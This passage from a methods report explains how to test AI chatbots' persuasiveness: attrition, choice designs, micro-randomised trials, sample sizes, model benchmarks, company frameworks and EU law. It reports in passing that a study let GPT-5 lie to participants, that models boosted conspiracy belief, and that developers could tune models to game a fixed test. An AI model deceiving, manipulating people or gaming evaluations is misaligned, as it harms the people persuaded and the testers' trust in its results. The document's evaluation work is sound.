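2. **The missing people could have given any answer.** If their final answers could all have been 0 in one group and 10 in the other, the effect could lie anywhere between 3.6 points in the expected direction and 2.2 points in the opposite one.

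The second calculation is far too pessimistic, because these people had already answered the question once, and in the control group most people's first and second answers were almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). The first calculation is a more useful check, and it still shows the effect. With a loss of 2% or 3%, even the second calculation would have given a fairly narrow range.

Drop-out also narrows the population the result applies to, even when it is equal in every group. The control group had to record an audio message too, so people in a shared office or who disliked speaking to a computer could have left any of the groups. Of the 1,082 people who accepted the study on Prolific, 57% reached the final analysis. The result applies to people who were willing and able to talk aloud about feminism. They may be similar to the audience for a voice assistant, but not to the public as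 a whole.

### Letting some participants choose

An experiment that assigns everyone to talk with an AI can't show whether people who would choose to do so are easier or harder to persuade than those who wouldn't. Political scientists faced the same problem when studying partisan television, because their laboratory experiments included people who would never watch it at home.

In 2011, Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski proposed adding a third group that gets to choose. Some participants must talk to the persuasive chatbot, some must have a neutral chat, and the rest pick one of the two. Because assignment to the three groups is random, each contains about the same share of people who would choose the persuasive chatbot. Let $\alpha$ be that share, which the tester can observe in the choice group. Then

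$$\text{effect on choosers} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{choice}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{neutral}}}{\alpha} \qquad \text{effect on others} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{persuasion}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{choice}}}{1 - \alpha}$$

The first formula works because people who would pick the neutral chat have the same experience in the choice group as in the neutral group. Any difference between the two groups must therefore come from people who would pick the persuasive chat.

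Suppose the final scores average 50 in the neutral group, 56 in the persuasion group and 50.6 in the choice group, where 20% pick the persuasive chatbot. The ordinary comparison gives an effect of 6 pp. The effect on choosers is 0.6/0.2 = 3 pp, and the effect on everyone else is (6 − 0.6)/0.8 = 6.75 pp. In this example, the chatbot works best on people who wouldn't choose to talk to it, and making it available moves the average by only 0.6 pp. With other numbers, the choosers could be the easiest to persuade.

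The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval extends about 11 pp either side of the 3 pp estimate, because dividing by 0.2 makes the error five times as large. Reducing that margin to 2 pp would require about 30,000 people in each of the two groups in the formula.

Asking people beforehand which conversation they would prefer makes better use of the same participants. Dean Knox and colleagues set out the statistics for this design in 2019, and Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues used it that year to study partisan media. Everyone states a preference, and the software then randomly assigns them either to a particular option or to a free choice. In the example, about 200 people in each group assigned to a particular option would have said they preferred the persuasive chatbot. Comparing these two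 sets of 200 gives a margin of about 4.9 pp instead of 11.

This version relies on people doing what they said they would, and the free-choice group shows how often they don't. Knox and colleagues' method then calculates how far this mismatch could change the result. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found that partisan media could polarise both their regular audience and people who would otherwise have avoided them. A persuasive chatbot's effects on people who wouldn't choose to use it are therefore worth measuring too, since a company might one day put it into a product they already use.

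The options have to be realistic. If the only alternative is a chat about office work, many people will pick politics out of boredom, whereas at home they could watch a film or go to bed. A better test would let people finish early for the same pay. Even then, the share who choose the conversation would probably be far higher than the roughly 1% who responded to the Meta advertisement, because participants have already sat down to do a study. A tester can use the experiment to estimate the effect on people who choose the conversation, but should use real invitations to estimate what share of people would start one.

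## Designing a trial that varies the moment

Most experiments so far have tested people whenever they happened to take part and reported the average effect. To find out whether a chatbot persuades people more at some moments than at others, a tester has to vary the moment on purpose. The simplest way is a factorial experiment, which combines every version of one factor with every version of another.

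A trial could recruit hospital staff who work long shifts. Software would randomly invite each volunteer either just before or just after a shift, and randomly assign either a persuasive conversation or a neutral chat, which makes four groups. If the chatbot's effect is 8 percentage points before a shift and 12 after it, the interaction is 4 percentage points. The staff would work the shift anyway, so the researchers don't have to tire them out. The design can show whether people are easier to persuade at the end of a shift, but it can't separate tiredness from hunger or the time of day.

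Who turns up can also bias the result. If the most exhausted staff go straight home, those who take part after a shift will be hardier than average, and the tester may underestimate how much working a shift changes the AI's effect. The report should give the number of people who started a session at each time.

Some questions don't need the neutral chat. For example, to find out whether distraction changes which of two chatbots is more persuasive, a tester can test each chatbot with and without distraction. Distraction may raise or lower everyone's ratings, but that shift is the same for both chatbots, so it cancels out when the tester compares them.

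### How many people an interaction needs

With $N$ participants, half of them in the control group, the standard error of the average effect is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the final scores. If the tester splits the sample into two equal groups, such as tired and rested people, the standard error of the difference between the effects in the two groups is $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, because the comparison uses four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants.

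The sample-size formula used for repeated conversations gives a study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with the usual 5% significance test. Because the standard error of an interaction is twice as large, detecting an interaction of size $\delta$ takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of that size:

$$N_{\text{interaction}} = \left(\frac{11.2\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

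With a standard deviation of 20 points, the numbers are:

| What the study has to detect | Size (pp) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 4 | 784 |
| Average effect | 2 | 3,136 |
| Difference in effect between two equal groups | 4 | 3,136 |
| Difference in effect between two equal groups | 2 | 12,544 |

An interaction half the size of the average effect therefore needs 16 times as many people, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He considers half the size a reasonable default because the effect then varies between groups but is fairly stable. If the chatbot moved tired people by 8 pp and rested people not at all, the interaction would be twice the average effect, and the same sample would be enough to estimate both.

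A study with 80% power for the average effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half that size. When such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if 100 people are enough to detect an effect in one condition, 800 are needed to test whether a second condition reduces it by 70%.

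Unequal groups require a larger sample. If only a tenth of participants are tired, detecting the 2 pp difference takes about 34,800 people instead of the 12,544 needed with equal groups, so it is worth recruiting tired people deliberately. Adjusting for first answers reduces the 12,544 to about 4,500 if first and final answers have a correlation of 0.8.

### The danger of searching for differences

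A tester who has recorded sleep, meals, mood and company can split the sample in dozens of ways. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Data Colada suspects that researchers found many published interactions by splitting their samples by one characteristic after another until they got a significant result.

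Another mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one but not the other. Suppose the estimated effect is 5 pp among tired people and 3 pp among rested people, each with a standard error of 2 pp. Only the first is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 2 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.5 to 7.5 pp, so the study can't show which group is easier to persuade.

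The usual remedy is to name one or two interactions in a public plan before collecting data, and to label everything else exploratory. A stricter significance threshold also protects against false alarms, but it requires more participants. The standard Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons would raise the number needed from 12,544 to about 23,900.

### Randomising the same person many times

A phone app can reach the same person when they are tired on Monday and rested on Tuesday. Health researchers use this in the micro-randomised trial, in which software randomly decides, many times for each person, whether to send a message. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2022), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain the design using HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk more. It works as follows:

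1. The researchers choose decision points, the moments at which a message might be useful. HeartSteps had five a day, at times each participant picked around commuting, lunch, mid-afternoon and the evening. Over 42 days, that made 210.
2. At each point, the software checks whether the person is available. HeartSteps sent nothing if the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving, already walking or had just finished exercising. Participants could also mute it for up to eight hours.
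3. If the person is available, the software randomises. HeartSteps suggested a walk with probability 0.3, suggested a brief movement such as standing up with probability 0.3, and otherwise sent nothing. This meant about three suggestions a day, because a pilot had shown that roughly one a day went unseen in a bag or coat pocket.
4. The software records a near-term outcome, which for HeartSteps was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The researchers thought that 15 minutes might be too short for people to act, and that an hour would include too much unrelated walking.
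5. It also records the person's state and surroundings just before each decision, such as location and weather, so that researchers can later check when the messages worked best.

The quantity that researchers estimate is the causal excursion effect:

$$\beta(t,s) = E\left[\,Y_{t+1}(\bar{A}_{t-1},1) - Y_{t+1}(\bar{A}_{t-1},0)\;\middle|\; I_t(\bar{A}_{t-1})=1,\; S_t(\bar{A}_{t-1})=s\,\right]$$

$t$ is the decision point, and $\bar{A}_{t-1}$ is the sequence of messages the trial has sent before it. The 1 means sending a message now, and the 0 means not sending one. $Y_{t+1}$ is the outcome that follows. The conditions after the vertical bar are $I_t = 1$, meaning the person is available, and $S_t = s$, meaning they are in state $s$, for example tired. Availability and state both depend on $\bar{A}_{t-1}$ because earlier messages may have changed them.

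*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) describes these effects as contrasts between "excursions" from the trial's schedule. The person gets messages on the usual random schedule until time $t$, when a message is either sent or withheld regardless of the schedule. The result therefore depends on the schedule, so an effect measured at three messages a day may not hold at ten.

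If the probability of sending a message is the same at every available moment, the researcher can estimate the effect of messages on tired people with a subtraction. Using only the moments when people were tired, the researcher subtracts the average outcome after no message from the average outcome after a message. Qian and colleagues describe a weighted regression for trials in which the probability changes.

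The software randomises the message but not the person's state, so a larger effect when people are tired doesn't prove that tiredness causes the difference. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to learn when a message works best.

### What two health apps found

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports the HeartSteps trial, which had 44 adults and allowed up to 9,240 randomisations. A walking suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by 24% on average. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that people in HeartSteps responded mainly at the beginning and that the effect did not last the full six weeks. The effect also faded in a six-week study of students, where motivational texts initially added about 730 steps a day.

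An average over six weeks can therefore understate the effect in the first week and overstate it in the last. A tester who wants to know what happens to long-term users needs a longer trial. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a planned year-long successor to HeartSteps.

In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) tested reminders from Drink Less, a British app for people who want to drink less alcohol. At 8 pm every day for 30 days, the software randomly sent each of 349 users the standard reminder to fill in their diary (30%), one of 30 new messages (30%) or nothing (40%), for a total of 10,470 randomisations.

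| Opened the app | No notification (%) | Standard reminder (%) | New message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 3.6 | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Within 24 hours | 28.0 | 34.2 | 35.1 |

After adjustment, a notification made people about 3.5 times as likely to open the app within an hour (interval 2.9 to 4.3), but only 1.26 times as likely within 24 hours. The gain fell from about 9 percentage points to about 7. Roughly a quarter of the extra visits in the first hour were probably ones people would otherwise have made later that day. A tester who measured only the first hour would have counted those visits as new.

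Bell and colleagues found no clear change in the effect over the month. They estimated that it shrank by 0.7% a day, but the interval ran from a fall of 2.5% a day to a rise of 1.2%. Compounded from the first day to the thirtieth, that range includes both a halving and an increase of about 40%. They had planned for 1,200 people in this part of the study and got less than a third of that, partly because 40% of users did not consent. The trial was also too small to show whether the effect depended on recent use of the app or on a notification the day before.

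The trial couldn't show that 8 pm is a good time to send the reminder, because every randomisation took place at 8 pm. In *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020) explain that they moved the reminder from 11 am because they thought people might be both at greater risk of heavy drinking and more likely to use the app in the evening. To compare times of day, they would have needed decision points at several different times.

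### Why beliefs are harder than steps

A tester of persuasive AI can copy most of this design, including the decision points, the availability rules and the record of people's states. The outcome is harder to measure because a person whom a chatbot persuades at noon may still be persuaded at 6 pm, whereas a walk at noon has little influence on how far someone walks at 6 pm. If the effect lasts, what people think at moments without a message no longer shows what they would think without the chatbot.

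The excursion effect is the effect of one more message on top of the earlier ones, which may not be the number the tester wants. Suppose the first conversation about net zero moves people by 8 percentage points and each later one adds 2. The average over ten conversations is 2.6 points, less than a third of the first conversation's effect.

Carry-over can also create a false link between tiredness and persuasion. If people start the trial rested on Monday and are tired by Friday, the first conversation, which is the most effective, will usually happen when they are rested. Rested people will then seem easier to persuade even if tiredness makes no difference.

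Using a new topic at each decision point, in random order, is more practical than waiting for the effect to fade, since more than a third of it can remain after a month. Participants state their views on all the topics when they sign up, so that the tester can adjust for those views. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 2 pp difference took about 4,500 people after this adjustment. If 300 people each have 15 conversations, half of them neutral, the trial has 4,500 conversations. Its precision would be about the same, provided that people are tired about half the time and that how far someone moves on one topic is only weakly related to how far they move on the next.

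New topics don't remove all the carry-over. By the fifth conversation, many participants will have worked out that the chatbot often tries to change their minds, and knowing this can halve its effect. The tester should therefore report results from each participant's first conversation separately, even though 300 first conversations are far too few to detect an interaction.

Another difference is that HeartSteps counted steps with a wristband, without interrupting anyone, whereas measuring an opinion means asking a question. Researchers have to ask it even after moments when they sent no message, and people may tire of answering. Software can record clicks, purchases and donations automatically, so trials that measure these outcomes can use the design of the health trials with little change.

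### Testing a system that chooses its own moments

If a system has its own rule for when to send messages, a tester can measure whether that rule makes the system more persuasive. The tester randomly assigns each person once, at the start of the trial, to either the system's timing or another schedule. The treatment is the whole timing rule rather than any single message.

BariFit, a programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery, compared two formulas for setting each day's step goal. It assigned each participant to one formula for 120 days and measured their average daily steps over that period. Qian and colleagues, who use BariFit as an example, recommend randomising once when researchers have two complete rules to compare, and micro-randomising when they are still trying to find a good rule. One trial can do both for different parts of an app, as BariFit did.

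A good comparison for a persuasive chatbot is a schedule that sends the same messages at random times. Both must send the same number of messages, because otherwise a system that sends six a week might beat a schedule that sends three simply through repetition. To ensure this, the software can pair people so that whenever the system messages one, the other gets the same message at a random time that week. A third group that gets no persuasive messages is needed to measure the system's total effect, as opposed to what its timing adds.

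Everyone should answer the final questions on the same dates. If people answered right after their last message, the system could appear more persuasive just because its message was more recent. The analysis should also include people the system never messaged because it found no good moment, since its rule caused it to miss them.

This comparison needs relatively few people because it involves two averages instead of four. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2 pp advantage for the system's timing takes 3,136 people, plus those in the third group. But the comparison doesn't show which moments produced any advantage.

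Bell and colleagues' study also compared whole schedules. Some users got the standard reminder every day at 11 am, some got the random mix at 8 pm, and some got nothing. The median user stopped using the app after 11, 11 and 7 days respectively, but in a study this small those differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). So notifications had a large effect in the next hour but didn't clearly keep people using the app for longer. The two notification schedules differed in frequency and wording as well as time, so even a clear difference between their results wouldn't have shown that timing was responsible.

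Statisticians are working on ways to estimate long-term effects from micro-randomised trials, and *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) is one attempt. For now, a direct comparison of timing rules is easier to interpret.

Bell and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and error, to decide when to send notifications. If the software learns from all the participants during a trial, people who join in the last week face a different timing rule from those who joined in the first. The tester can freeze the timing rule before the trial starts, or let the software keep learning and report the results for early and late participants separately.

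### Asking after every message

The moment also matters within a conversation, because an early message may cause all of the change in a person's view. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a claim, from 0 to 100, before a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5, after each of its messages and at the end. In most conditions there were four messages, and GPT-5 argued against the person's first answer.

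In one group, 84 Americans discussed whether social media are making people stupid. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the participants' answers into two patterns. Forty-four people moved by an average of only 4 points. The other 40 moved by an average of 44 points, with a large early shift and a partial return later. If this pattern is real, a tester who measured only the final answer would miss the peak, and someone who left halfway through might be more persuaded than someone who stayed.

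The evidence for it is thin. The algorithm would have produced two groups from almost any data, and Moore and colleagues say the groups they found mostly reflect how far people moved overall. The study had 255 participants, only nine of whom had a control conversation. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of nine people has a margin of error of about 15 points.

Moore and colleagues also warn that asking people for their view repeatedly may lead them to hold it steady. Someone who has just entered 70 may enter 70 again to seem consistent, or may notice how far they have moved and correct for it. Either response could produce a large early shift followed by little further change.

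To check for this, a tester can question a random half of participants after every message and the other half only at the end, in both the chatbot and control groups. But how much the questions change the chatbot's effect is itself an interaction. With 1,000 people, its margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the check would catch only a serious distortion.

It may be better to ask each person once during the conversation, after a randomly chosen message, and then stop. The tester can still trace how opinion changes from message to message by comparing people asked at different points, and nobody has an earlier mid-conversation answer to stay consistent with. Detecting a 4-percentage-point effect at each of four points takes 4 × 784 = 3,136 people, including the controls.

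Simulated participants would be far cheaper than real ones, but Moore and colleagues' results show that they can be misleading. When an ordinary language model played the participant, a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false ranked second out of six, ahead of most of the leading models. Moore and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks a set of linked beliefs and adjusts their probabilities after each message. It ranked the naive persuader last, as one would hope, but it predicted real people's answers hardly better than the ordinary model did. Its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145. The simulator also leaves out many of the social and emotional influences on persuasion, so it can't replace an experiment with tired or distracted people.

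### Protecting participants

This trial looks for the moments when people are easiest to influence, which creates risks that an ordinary persuasion test doesn't have. The safest approach is to study states that occur anyway. For example, researchers can invite people before or after a normal shift, or before or after lunch, without keeping anyone awake or hungry. A mild distraction, such as counting symbols on a screen, is usually acceptable too. The availability rule should exclude states such as grief or intoxication, in which people may be unable to give proper consent, and should also stop messages when someone is driving.

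The trial should use topics where a changed opinion does little harm, such as bus lanes or the design of a local park. The chatbot can argue for a randomly chosen side, so that the trial doesn't push all participants in one direction. A result about bus lanes may not hold for medicines or savings, and the trial's write-up should say so.

Before they consent, participants should know that messages may arrive at any time of day, what the app records about their sleep and location, and how to mute the app or leave the trial. They don't need to know in advance which side the chatbot will take. People who refuse to share sleep and location data may differ from those who agree, so the trial report should give the percentage who refused.

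When a trial lasts for weeks, the debrief has to wait until the end, because explaining the purpose after the first conversation would change the later ones. Moore and colleagues' instructions allowed GPT-5 to lie, but each participant was debriefed after a single session. In a long trial, the chatbot should use only claims that the researchers have checked. The debrief should list the topics, give the best arguments on the other side and let people withdraw their data.

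Researchers also need to be careful about what they release. If they find that people are 2 percentage points easier to persuade after a night shift, publishing that result helps regulators and companies protect those people. They can publish it without releasing any system trained to predict when a particular person will be easiest to persuade, which would be a tool for manipulation.

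## Reporting a result and judging one made by others

A trial that varies timing, context or a person's state can require thousands of participants and several weeks, but most readers will see only one number from it. That number is much better evidence of which of two systems is more persuasive under the same conditions than of how much either would change opinions outside the trial.

### A benchmark of seven models

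For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, three Yale researchers compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people from Prolific. The models argued about two US policies, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The outcome was whether people supported the policy afterwards, so an effect of one percentage point means one more or one fewer supporter per hundred people, not a one-unit shift on an attitude scale.

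In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots argued for the lower fees and against the higher wage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. xAI's Grok 4 had the smallest effect on college fees, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the smallest on the wage. Even Grok's 18.8 pp effect on college fees was larger than the 13.5 pp effect of a short video in which a person made the case.

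The minimum-wage comparison with a human video is less reliable. A technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study. Reweighting that result to match the new participants lowered it from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The models averaged 13.6 points, which is 3.9 more than the original figure and 7.7 more than the reweighted one.

In the second experiment, run in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's view. The table shows effects in percentage points, averaged over both issues.

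| Model | Overall | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Bare instruction to persuade | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall ranking was the same on both issues, but it depended on the prompt. GPT-5 ranked first with the bare instruction and last with the instruction to use information. GPT-4.1 also did worse with that instruction in the first experiment (12.7 pp against 17.1), so the drop is probably not due to chance. Yet in the 19-model study, an instruction to use facts raised GPT-4.5's effect by 5 points. The overall column averages two prompts, and a tester who used only one would have published a different ranking.

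All four models had much larger effects when arguing for a policy than against it. Each person's first answer determined which side the chatbot took, so the researchers can't tell whether the models argue better for liberal positions or whether the people who started out opposed were easier to move.

The ranking of the models is more certain than the size of their effects. Claude's overall effect has a 95% interval from about 9 to 29 percentage points, which overlaps with Grok's interval of about 6 to 18. These intervals are wide mainly because every model's effect varied with the issue and the direction. All the models faced the same issues and directions, so much of that variation cancels out when we compare them. On the minimum wage alone, Claude's lead over Grok was 6.0 points, with a margin of error of at most 4. Claude's lead over GPT-5 was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

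The 18.7 pp figure would be a very poor forecast for a new topic. The published averages and standard errors imply that Claude's effect was about 32 pp when it argued for lower college fees and about 7 pp when it argued against them. With only four combinations of issue and direction, a prediction interval for a fifth combination would run from roughly −30 to 67 pp.

### Should everyone use the same test?

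The two experiments also show why a fixed test would be useful. Grok 4 was tested in both, and its effect on the college-fees issue was 18.8 pp in the first and 12.0 pp in the second. Because the design changed between them, the drop doesn't show that Grok had become less persuasive. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers could have determined by keeping the design the same.

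A fixed test would also save money, since testers could reuse the materials and the analysis. A developer that ran it on every new model could spot a sudden jump in the score before millions of people had access to the model.

But the results of a fixed test would gradually become harder to interpret. People may get used to arguing with chatbots, which would lower the scores even if the models hadn't changed. Once developers know the topics, they can also tune a model to get the score they want. And a standard prompt can put one model at a disadvantage, as the information prompt apparently did with GPT-5.

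Pressure to keep costs down may also push testers to drop human participants. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now updates its models more often and therefore needs evaluations that scale, including automated ones. Akbulut and colleagues argue that automated benchmarks are not enough to test for manipulation, because an attempt succeeds only if it changes a person's view.

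A reasonable compromise is to keep a small core of the test fixed, change the other topics each year and include one old model every time. Suppose the old model's effect falls from 12 to 9 percentage points while a new model scores 14. The new model leads by 5 points under this year's conditions, but its score shouldn't be compared with last year's scores because the old model's result has changed. The best choice of old model is one whose weights anyone can download, because its developer can't alter or withdraw the testers' copy. Testers should also try each new model with several prompts and publish the result for each.

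### A form for reporting the result

The form below contains what a reader needs in order to judge a persuasion test. It describes an invented chatbot called Tern.

| Item | Entry for Tern |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Average effect of one conversation on agreement with a national policy, among UK adults on a paid survey panel, compared with a neutral chat |
| System | March version with its normal safeguards, instructions to use facts, replies within a second |
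| People | 6,000 adults, half in each group; 2% of each group dropped out after assignment |
| States recorded | 6% rated their tiredness at 7 or more out of 10, 9% were eating, 5% were also watching something |
| Moment | Participants chose when to start; 84% did so between 9:00 and 18:00 |
| Order and wording | One policy per person, in one of five random wordings; the consent form mentioned an AI but not its aim |
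| Outcome | Agreement from 0 to 100, and signing a real petition |
| Delay | Immediately and after one month, when 60% returned |
| Participation rate | In a separate trial, 2% of app users who saw an offer of a conversation had one |
| Average | 8.0 pp immediately (5.9 to 10.1) and 3.1 pp after a month (1.3 to 4.9); 18% signed, against 12% in the control group |
| Range across settings | 12 randomly drawn policies, from 1.9 pp (fox hunting) to 14.2 pp (rail tickets) |
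| Prediction interval | 0.9 to 15.1 pp for another policy from the same list |
| Untested conditions | Other countries, very tired or distracted people, repeated conversations, messages that Tern sends first, disclosure of its aim |

The system line is easy to leave out, but the details it records can determine the result. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that several models could substantially increase belief in a conspiracy theory. An instruction to give only accurate information sharply reduced that effect, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused the task. Reply speed belongs on the same line, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI held to human speed and message length did no better than coached debaters.

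Each of Tern's 12 policies had 500 participants, and after the tester removed sampling error, the effects varied between policies with a standard deviation of 3 pp. The standard error of the average over policies is 1.08 pp, which gives the interval from 5.9 to 10.1. The prediction interval adds the variation between policies:

$$8.0 \pm 2.23\sqrt{3^2 + 1.08^2} = 0.9 \text{ to } 15.1$$

Even this wider interval applies only to a thirteenth policy tested on similar people at similar desks. It does not cover someone who gets a message from Tern at midnight.

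A newspaper could accurately summarise the test as "AI chatbot shifts opinions by 8 points in one conversation". A report based on the whole form would read quite differently:

> Tern moved paid UK participants by about 8 points on average, and about 3 points a month later. On another policy, the immediate effect could be anywhere from 1 to 15 points. Nearly all the participants were alert and undistracted. Only 2% of app users who were offered a conversation accepted. If they respond as the paid participants did, the average effect on everyone offered one is 0.16 points. The test provides no evidence about repeated conversations or about messages that Tern sends at moments it chooses.

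A reader can judge someone else's study by filling in the same form from the published article and seeing what is missing. The form for the seven-model benchmark, for example, would have clear entries for the prompts and the participants, but none for a later follow-up or for an action such as signing a petition.

### What company rules call for

Rules about AI usually concern manipulation, which is narrower than persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence that a person can examine and reject. A persuasion test measures the combined effect of both, so a high score does not by itself show that a system is manipulative.

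Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, defines a "critical capability level" as a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

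A single test average is not enough to show that a model meets this definition. The effect has to occur in particular high-stakes settings and over the course of people's interactions with the model, and it has to change behaviour as well as beliefs. Harm on a severe scale also depends on how many people the model reaches. Google DeepMind says it tries to test models with the kinds of additions others are likely to build around them. For manipulation, that could reasonably include software that chooses when to message someone, which would bring the test closer to a worst case.

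The framework sets no threshold in percentage points. The company uses "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results and expert opinion, to flag that a model may reach the level before its next full assessment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on independent external testing in its chapter on harmful manipulation. But the company still decides whether 8 pp counts as a "substantial" change. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published on Substack, criticises the framework more broadly for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

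OpenAI rated its models' persuasion risk until April 2025, and its recent models had reached "medium" by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which dangerous capabilities need safeguards, now tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

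Whether persuasion belongs on the list depends partly on which outcome is meant. Persuasion might fail the last of these criteria when an opinion shifts and then drifts back over a few months, but it seems to meet that criterion when someone sends their savings to a fraudster during the conversation.

OpenAI now handles persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even among the research categories, which are for risks the company is still learning to measure.

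OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. This is a limit on use, so a campaign could breach it without persuading anyone, and a test's average result wouldn't show whether it had. A later version, dated 29 October 2026, lists human agency among its five core values and says that models should help people make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow this version. The Preparedness Framework may change too, since OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

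### What European law calls for

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both bans apply only when the practice causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". They add that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

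Both therefore call for evidence about effects in the real world. An average can hide the effects that matter most. Suppose a chatbot talks one user in a thousand into handing over their savings. The average effect is only 0.1 percentage points, far too small for most experiments to detect, but the harm to each of those users is significant.

Experiments can't ethically cause significant harm, so Akbulut and colleagues use small stakes as an indicator of it. They also argue that minor harm to each person can add up to serious harm to society, and that attempts to manipulate people deserve attention even when they fail. Both are reasons to test for more than the law strictly bans.

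Passing states such as hunger, tiredness and a bad mood probably don't count as vulnerabilities under the Act, because the ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. A system that contacts people when they are tired therefore probably doesn't break this ban for that reason alone. Some cases are borderline, such as exhaustion caused by a disabling illness, or by night shifts that someone takes because they are in debt.

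The ban on manipulative techniques might still apply, because it doesn't require the person to belong to a vulnerable group. If a company designed a system to wait until people were too tired to think clearly and then sell them a ruinous loan, the timing could be part of the technique. Evidence that a chatbot is 2 points more persuasive at midnight would not be enough, since a regulator would also have to show that significant harm was likely.

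### Errors a reader can spot

The most common mistake is to quote a test average as a forecast. Multiplying Tern's 8 points by 40 million voters gives 3.2 million changed minds, but this assumes that every voter has a conversation, pays as much attention as a paid participant and keeps their new view. If 2% of them take part and we use the effect measured a month later, the same calculation gives about 25,000. That is still a rough guess, because people who accept the offer of a conversation may differ from those on a survey panel.

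A null result from paid participants can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 300 people and finds an effect of 1.5 pp, which isn't statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the confidence interval runs from about −4 to 7 pp, so the chatbot could be nearly as persuasive as Tern. A larger test would narrow the interval, but a single compulsory conversation still wouldn't show the effect of a chatbot that chooses when to raise a subject or builds a friendship with someone over several months. If the effect was small because the model refused to argue, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when asked to promote conspiracies, the result is evidence about the model's safeguards, not about what it could do if someone bypassed them.

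Readers should be suspicious when a striking result concerns a group or tactic that the researchers picked out after seeing the data. The seven-model benchmark includes one such analysis, which the researchers properly label as exploratory. They used AI models to identify ten persuasion strategies in the conversations and rate how strongly each appeared. Calls to action, such as urging people to contact their representative, had the strongest link with changes of view, at 0.38 points on a five-point scale for each extra point in the rating. But a chatbot may suggest calling a representative mainly to people who have already started to agree with it. A headline such as "Calls to action make AI more persuasive" would present a pattern that still needs testing as a finding. The quickest way to check whether an analysis was chosen in advance is to read the study's published plan.

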